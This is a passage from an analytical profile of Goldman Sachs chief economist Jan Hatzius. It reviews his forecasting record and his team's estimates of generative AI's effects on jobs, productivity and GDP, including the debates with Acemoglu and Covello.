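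The index was also limited in how it measured leverage, which was so important in Hatzius's mortgage forecasts. It used only the rate of change in securities dealers' leverage, so it could capture dealers cutting their leverage, which hurts growth, but not the danger that had built up while leverage was high.

Later research supports a narrow use for these indexes. *Assessing and Combining Financial Conditions Indexes* reports that most could predict share returns and unexpected changes in the economy up to a quarter ahead, but not reliably once 2007–12 was excluded. This may be because financial conditions matter only when they become very bad.

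### What the prizes measure

Hatzius is the only person to have won the Lawrence R. Klein Award for forecasting three times, in 2009, 2011 and 2025. Arizona State University's W. P. Carey School of Business gives the award to the forecaster with the most accurate record over four years, based on the predictions that economists submit each January to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators. About 50 economists take part, across four categories of forecast, according to the school's *Disappointing recovery, not much growth in sight* (2011). The 2025 award covered 2021 to 2024. In the school's *Goldman Sachs chief economist wins Blue Chip Forecasting Award* (2025), the economist Dennis Hoffman said that Hatzius's average errors on the main variables were consistently smaller than the consensus's.

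These wins are good evidence of skill at forecasting the year ahead. The award does not cover predictions made later in the year or test whether the forecaster was right for the right reasons. It also ranks forecasters against each other, so someone can win despite a large error if others made larger ones. The first two wins overlap because both counted the January forecasts for 2007 and 2008.

Luck also plays a part. If 50 equally good forecasters had competed for each award from 2009 to 2025, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them won three times. Hatzius accepted the 2025 award on behalf of his team.

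Institutional Investor ranks analysts by asking professional investors which ones they value. Those investors may reward clear writing, useful data or a quick answer to a question as well as accuracy. Hatzius and his team have ranked first every year since 2012, including 2022, when inflation proved one of their forecasts badly wrong.

### Growth, inflation and the soft landing

Three forecasts since the pandemic show how his record varies. The figures for growth and inflation outcomes are those first published.

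| Date | Goldman's forecast | Other forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | US growth of 6.4% in 2021 | Consensus of about 4% | 5.7% |
| October 2021 | Core inflation back to 2% by the end of 2022 | Fed officials' median of 2.3% | 4.4% |
| November 2022 | 35% chance of recession within a year | Consensus of nearly two-thirds | No recession |

The first was a clear success. Goldman expected vaccines and government payments to produce a much stronger recovery than most forecasters expected. By March it had raised its forecast to about 7%, which was too high, but its January forecast was much closer to the outcome than the consensus was.

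Hatzius's inflation forecast was clearly wrong. In an October 2021 recording of Goldman Sachs' *Talks at GS*, the host asked whether he expected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to fall back to 2% by the end of 2022. He called that "a fair summary of our view". Core inflation was then 3.6%. He expected shortages of goods such as semiconductors to ease, and demand for goods to weaken as government support ended and people spent more on services again.

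Rick Rieder of the asset manager BlackRock, speaking alongside Hatzius, agreed that inflation would fall but thought wages would keep some of it high for longer. Core inflation instead rose above 5% in early 2022, and the Fed raised interest rates by more than four percentage points that year. Most forecasters also underestimated inflation, but Hatzius's forecast was lower than even the Fed's.

Many economists then expected the rate rises to cause a recession. Egan later recalled in *He predicted the '08 crash* that Hatzius had predicted a soft landing, in which inflation would fall to target without a recession. His team argued that the overheating in the labour market consisted mainly of an extraordinary number of unfilled jobs. Employers could cancel vacancies without dismissing workers, so wage growth could slow with little rise in unemployment. Goldman forecast core inflation of about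 3% by late 2023, and it was 2.9% that December, with unemployment still below 4%. Growth was much stronger than the roughly 1% Goldman had expected. Inflation was still above the Fed's 2% target, so the soft landing was incomplete, but Hatzius had been right that the economy would avoid a recession.

### Trump and the cost of tariffs

On 12 August 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, should "go out and get himself a new Economist". He did not name Hatzius, but he accused the bank of wrongly predicting that tariffs would hurt markets and consumers. He said that mostly companies and governments, many of them foreign, were paying the tariffs.

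An American importer pays the tariff to the government, but it can recover some of the money by charging customers more or persuading its foreign supplier to charge less. Goldman's economists had just published estimates that American businesses had absorbed 64% of the cost of the tariffs through June, consumers 22% and foreign exporters 14%. If the newer tariffs followed the pattern of the earliest ones, consumers' share would reach 67% by October. By these estimates, Trump was right that companies had paid most of the cost so far, but American companies had paid much more of it than foreign ones.

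Goldman did not replace Hatzius. David Mericle, the bank's chief US economist, told CNBC the next day that the team stood by its results. But the economists lowered their estimate in October, when they expected consumers to bear 55% of the cost by the end of the year, American businesses 22% and foreign exporters 18%.

Later evidence contradicted Trump's claim about foreigners. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in February 2026 that American companies and consumers had borne nearly 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Goldman had, if anything, overestimated the share foreign exporters would pay. The New York Fed's estimate does not separate the companies' share from the consumers', so it cannot confirm Goldman's forecast of how much consumers would pay. Core inflation ended 2025 at about 3%, slightly below the 3.2% Goldman had predicted in August.

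## How Goldman's economists came to publish on generative AI

Goldman's share analysts wrote about AI well before its economists did. In November 2016 a team led by Heath Terry, who covered internet companies, published *Profiles in Innovation: Artificial Intelligence*. It was mainly about which companies would profit from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following written rules. Terry's team also argued that the technology could end years of weak growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked.

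Hatzius came to the subject through the problem of measuring productivity. American productivity growth had slowed since the mid-2000s, even as smartphones and free online services spread. In "Doing the Sums on Productivity Paradox v2.0" (2015), he and his colleague Kris Dawsey argued that official statistics missed some of the gains from technology. Statisticians struggle to adjust prices for rapid improvements in quality, and they record almost no output when people use a free map or video service. The economists David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf replied in 2016 that such errors were real but had been just as large before the slowdown, so they could not explain it. Hatzius told Terry's team that AI should be easier to measure than phone apps, because it would mostly cut businesses' costs.

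### Who wrote the March 2023 report

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Twelve days later Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, on whether automation was about to speed up. They thought generative AI differed from earlier AI because it had general uses, produced original text and images, and responded to ordinary language. They expected that last feature to speed adoption, as Windows had for personal computers.

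Goldman's economists got the technology partly wrong. They described generative AI as two neural networks, one trying to fool the other, which is how some older image generators work. ChatGPT learned mainly by predicting the next word. The mistake does not affect their calculations, which depend on what AI can do, not how it works.

The report's cover lists Hatzius first, followed by Joseph Briggs, Devesh Kodnani and Giovanni Pierdomenico. But the title ends with "(Briggs/Kodnani)", and only those two signed the text, which suggests that they did most of the writing. Hatzius still endorsed the findings, since all four certified that the report reflected their personal views. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (2023) attributed the report to "Goldman economists led by Jan Hatzius". Hatzius did lead the team, but this description helped lead the public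 to see the report as his. The headline's "will" was also too strong, because the economists had written "could" and considered the results too uncertain to include in their forecasts.

### From tasks to 300 million jobs

Briggs and Kodnani used O*NET, an American database that describes the work done in more than 900 occupations. Their calculation had four steps:

1. From O*NET's 39 types of work activity, they chose 13 that generative AI might do, such as processing information, scheduling and keeping records.
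2. They assumed that AI could do these activities up to a difficulty of 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale. Reviewing a budget scores 4, so it counted. Studying international tax law scores 6, so it did not.
3. They weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity, and added up the share that AI could do. They set this share to zero for jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour.
4. They averaged across occupations, giving more weight to those that employ more people.

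In simplified form, an occupation's exposure is

*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*,

where each *w* is a task's weight, the weights sum to 1, and *x* is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it cannot. Take an invented office job with 40% of its weight on processing information at difficulty 3, 30% on analysing data at difficulty 5, and 30% on negotiating, which is not among the 13 activities. Its exposure is 40%. If AI could handle difficulty 5, exposure would rise to 70%.

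The economists estimated that about two-thirds of American occupations had some exposure to AI, and that in most of those AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work. Across the whole US economy, it could do 25% of the work, ranging from 46% in office support to 1% in cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds. The share was 44% in law, 6% in construction, and 24% across the euro area. For the rest of the world, the economists adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. This gave a global share of 18%, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

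The estimate counts full-time equivalents, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one exposed job, even if all four stay employed. If 300 million is 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion jobs. That is roughly half the world's workers, perhaps because the economists covered fewer countries or counted part-time workers as fractions. News reports often left out these details. Fortune (2024), for instance, placed all 300 million jobs in the United States and Europe.

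To estimate how many workers AI might replace, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that it would replace those in jobs where it could do at least 50% of the work, assist those in jobs where it could do 10% to 49%, and not affect the rest. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of American workers, assist 63% and not affect 30%. They chose the cut-offs for illustration and had no evidence that employers eliminate a job once AI can do half of it. An employer might instead keep everyone and produce more, or dismiss one worker in four when AI can do a quarter of the work.

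### From jobs to productivity and GDP

The estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth combines three effects. Employers produce the same output without the 7% of workers whom AI replaces. Most of those workers eventually find new jobs, which the economists assumed would be slightly less productive than the old ones. Workers who keep their jobs get more done. The gains arrive over ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted the technology.

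Most of the 1.5 points comes from workers who keep their jobs. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI replaced nobody, the boost was still about 1.2 points. The result therefore depends heavily on five earlier studies of firms that adopted AI. These studies found that productivity growth rose by 1.7 to 6.8 points a year, with a median of 2.6. Those firms used older kinds of AI, and the economists acknowledged that it was hard to extrapolate from them. Early adopters may also be unusually well placed to benefit.

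The assumed ability of AI also matters. In the weakest case, AI could only do tasks like skimming an article for its main point, and in the strongest, it could analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital.

| Assumed ability of AI | Share of US work exposed | Added productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Slightly weaker | 20% | 0.8 points |
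| Main case | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Slightly stronger | 26% | 2.4 points |
| Much stronger | 27% | 2.9 points |

Between the main case and the strongest case, the productivity gain almost doubles but exposure barely rises, so exposure cannot explain much of the difference. A more likely reason is that more jobs cross the 50% line, above which the model treats the whole job as replaceable. If adoption is slower, spreading the gains over 20 years halves the annual boost, and spreading them over 30 years cuts it to a third.

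The economists took some reassurance from history, because annual productivity growth had also risen by about 1.5 points after the electric motor and the personal computer, although in both cases the boom began about 20 years after the invention. They were more cautious about jobs. They cited research by David Autor and colleagues that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but also work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that since the 1980s technology had displaced workers faster than it created new roles. New occupations can account for most job growth without employing the people who lost the old jobs.

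The productivity boost averaged 1.4 points a year across the countries Goldman covers. From this the economists derived a 7% increase in annual global GDP, or almost $7 trillion, but they did not clearly show how. An extra 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15% over a decade, which is the figure Goldman Sachs gave later in 2023 for the long-run gain if all displaced workers found work and investment kept pace. The 7% is best read as a rough estimate of the effect's size.

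### Later forecasts and the argument inside Goldman

In November 2023 Briggs and Kodnani put AI into Goldman's growth forecasts for the first time. They expected a measurable effect on American GDP from 2027, rising to 0.4 points of extra annual growth by 2034, with smaller increases elsewhere. This was far below the full boost of 1.5 points, partly because Goldman's forecasts already assumed some technological progress, so adding the full boost would have counted part of it twice. Productivity growth from other sources was also slowing, and the economists thought adoption would take time.

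Kodnani reviewed the evidence in April 2024. Charts from that review, reprinted in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), show that few firms outside technology and similar industries were using AI. Unemployment was about the same in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI as in the rest. Manufacturers were shipping many more AI-related components, but AI investment was not yet noticeable in national accounts.

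*Gen AI* was an issue of Top of Mind, a Goldman series that presents competing views. The question on its cover was whether there was "too much spend, too little benefit". One of the sceptics was Jim Covello, who ran equity research in the division Hatzius heads. Covello expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion on AI and asked what problem was worth that much to solve. He argued that earlier technologies such as online shopping had been cheaper from the start than what they replaced, while AI meant using very expensive machines to do low-paid work. His analysts had found that AI could update their company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He also doubted that prices would fall quickly while Nvidia faced so little competition in AI chips.

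Covello thought investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months. But spending kept growing, and Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* put the expected total for large technology companies in 2026 at roughly $700 billion. Goldman's economists had also underestimated the boom, forecasting in 2023 that global AI investment could approach $200 billion by 2025. Heavy spending does not show whether the investment will produce the returns that Covello questioned.

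Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a narrower objection. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, but that only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be worth automating within ten years. He assumed average labour savings of 27% on each. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, he calculated a gain of 0.66% in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, or 0.53% after allowing for harder tasks. He expected GDP to rise by about 0.9% over the decade.

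Briggs's comparable productivity figure was 9.2%. In his reply, he attributed more than 80% of the gap to two disagreements. He assumed that falling costs would eventually lead businesses to automate 25% of tasks, while Acemoglu assumed 4.6%. He also counted gains from workers moving into new jobs and from new tasks, which Acemoglu left out because he did not think they were guaranteed.

Part of the gap came from timing. Acemoglu estimated the effect by 2034, while the 9.2% applied to the ten years after widespread adoption, whenever that came. A fairer comparison is with Goldman's estimate that AI would raise GDP by 6.1% by 2034, which is still nearly seven times Acemoglu's 0.9%. Acemoglu's 23% is also questionable because it came from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom systems that a chatbot does not. Briggs conceded that many exposed tasks were not yet worth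 automating and might not be within ten years.

Goldman's later work concentrated on displacement, which counts workers whose jobs disappear even if they find others. In 2025 its economists estimated that AI would displace 6–7% of American workers over a transition that Goldman Sachs describes as lasting about ten years. Briggs and Sarah Dong repeated the estimate in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). They derived it from a 15% rise in productivity and the past relationship between such gains and job losses. Because the 15% came from a model that already assumed 7% displacement, the estimate does not independently confirm the 7% from 2023. Allwork.Space's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Displace 9% Of The U.S. Workforce* (2026) reported that Briggs had raised the figure to 9%, or about 15 million people, by July.

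### What Hatzius has said about AI

AI can raise GDP through demand or through productivity. Building data centres creates demand straight away, and rising share prices encourage shareholders to spend more. AI raises productivity only when people use it to produce more per hour. Hatzius's statements can seem inconsistent to readers who don't separate these effects.

In his first long public comments on AI, in March 2024, Hatzius told Egan that it would "very, very likely" make many workers more productive. He said it would "destroy employment in some areas" and create jobs in others, but he found the short-term balance hard to predict. Fortune reported that he expected most of the extra growth around the end of the 2020s or the start of the 2030s.

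By 2025 many economists thought investment in AI was already driving growth. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that Jason Furman of Harvard had calculated that the American economy would have grown at a rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year without data centres and information technology. In early 2026 Hatzius told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

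He was relying on how GDP treats imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $70 million buys chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $70 million of imports, so American GDP rises by $30 million. Furman's figure did not subtract imports. Hatzius said much of the spending added to Taiwanese and Korean GDP instead. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* accepted that this view had become common among specialists but argued that it was incomplete. Goldman later settled on a small positive number, and in September 2026 its *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* put the net contribution at about 0.1 points.

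GDP may also miss some of what AI adds, which was Hatzius's concern in 2015. Lichtenberg's *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (2025) reports that Elsie Peng, Briggs and Dong, all from Hatzius's team, estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official figures. The $160 billion is about half a percent of one year's American GDP.

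In June 2026 Hatzius said at the Council on Foreign Relations that productivity growth was accelerating and that AI could add about 1.5 points a year over a ten-year transition. That estimate was unchanged from March 2023, although AI models had become far more capable. The National's *Goldman's chief economist optimistic about AI impact on growth* reported that Goldman had raised its forecast for long-term growth to 2.5%, from 1.75% before the pandemic.

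Government economists were less ready to credit AI with the acceleration. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had so far had only a small effect on total productivity, and attributed the acceleration mainly to developments that began before generative AI spread. This is compatible with Hatzius's forecast of later gains, but it weakens any claim that they have already arrived.

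In September he guessed that unemployment in ten years would be close to the current 4.1%. That is compatible with Goldman's displacement estimates, which include everyone who loses a job during the transition, while the unemployment rate includes only people out of work at a given time.

Then, in a note on 26 October 2026, Hatzius warned that AI's boost to growth through demand would peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Investment adds to growth only when it increases, so a company that spends $50 billion two years in a row adds nothing to growth in the second year. Hatzius expected AI investment to keep rising, but more slowly relative to GDP. He also estimated that gains in AI shares had added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year, equal to 0.25% of GDP, and that this effect would fade, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI’s boost to the U.S.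 economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*.

The note applied the reasoning behind his financial conditions index, that share prices and borrowing costs affect spending. Long-term interest rates had risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, and he thought this was partly because AI companies were borrowing so much. If the increase lasted, it would reduce GDP by a total of 0.6%.

Hatzius still expected the investment to pay off in higher productivity and profits. That same week, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had produced no financial gain for American companies outside technology. Hatzius did see an effect on jobs. Outside manufacturing, American industries where more firms used AI had slower employment growth and higher unemployment. The pattern was statistically significant, but it does not prove that AI was the cause, since industries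 already cutting staff may have had more reason to adopt it.

### Goldman's interest in AI

Goldman has a financial interest in enthusiasm about AI. Technology companies pay banks to arrange the share and bond sales that fund data centres, and excited investors trade more. The first page of slides by Briggs (2023), *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, discloses that Goldman seeks business from companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest affecting the research's objectivity. In the March 2023 report, the authors certified that the firm's business had not influenced their views, but analysts' pay depends partly on Goldman's profits, including those from investment banking, according to the disclosures.

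Goldman published disagreement about generative AI, which is evidence that its research wasn't simply a sales campaign. It gave prominent space to Acemoglu and to Covello, one of its most senior analysts, in an issue with a sceptical title. But even Covello advised clients to stay invested in chipmakers, power companies and large cloud providers, because he expected spending to continue whether or not it made sense. Clients also pay for original opinions, and Goldman can earn trading income from both optimists and pessimists.

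Hatzius's "basically zero" is better evidence of independence. AI companies benefited from the belief that their spending was holding up the economy, and President Trump had used it to argue against state regulation of AI. Hatzius contradicted that belief while technology companies were raising and spending record sums. His long-run estimate of 1.5 points still supports the case for that spending. The best protection against bias in that estimate is that Briggs and Kodnani published their main assumptions, so Acemoglu could replace their 25% of tasks with his own 4.6% and show how much of the gain disappeared.
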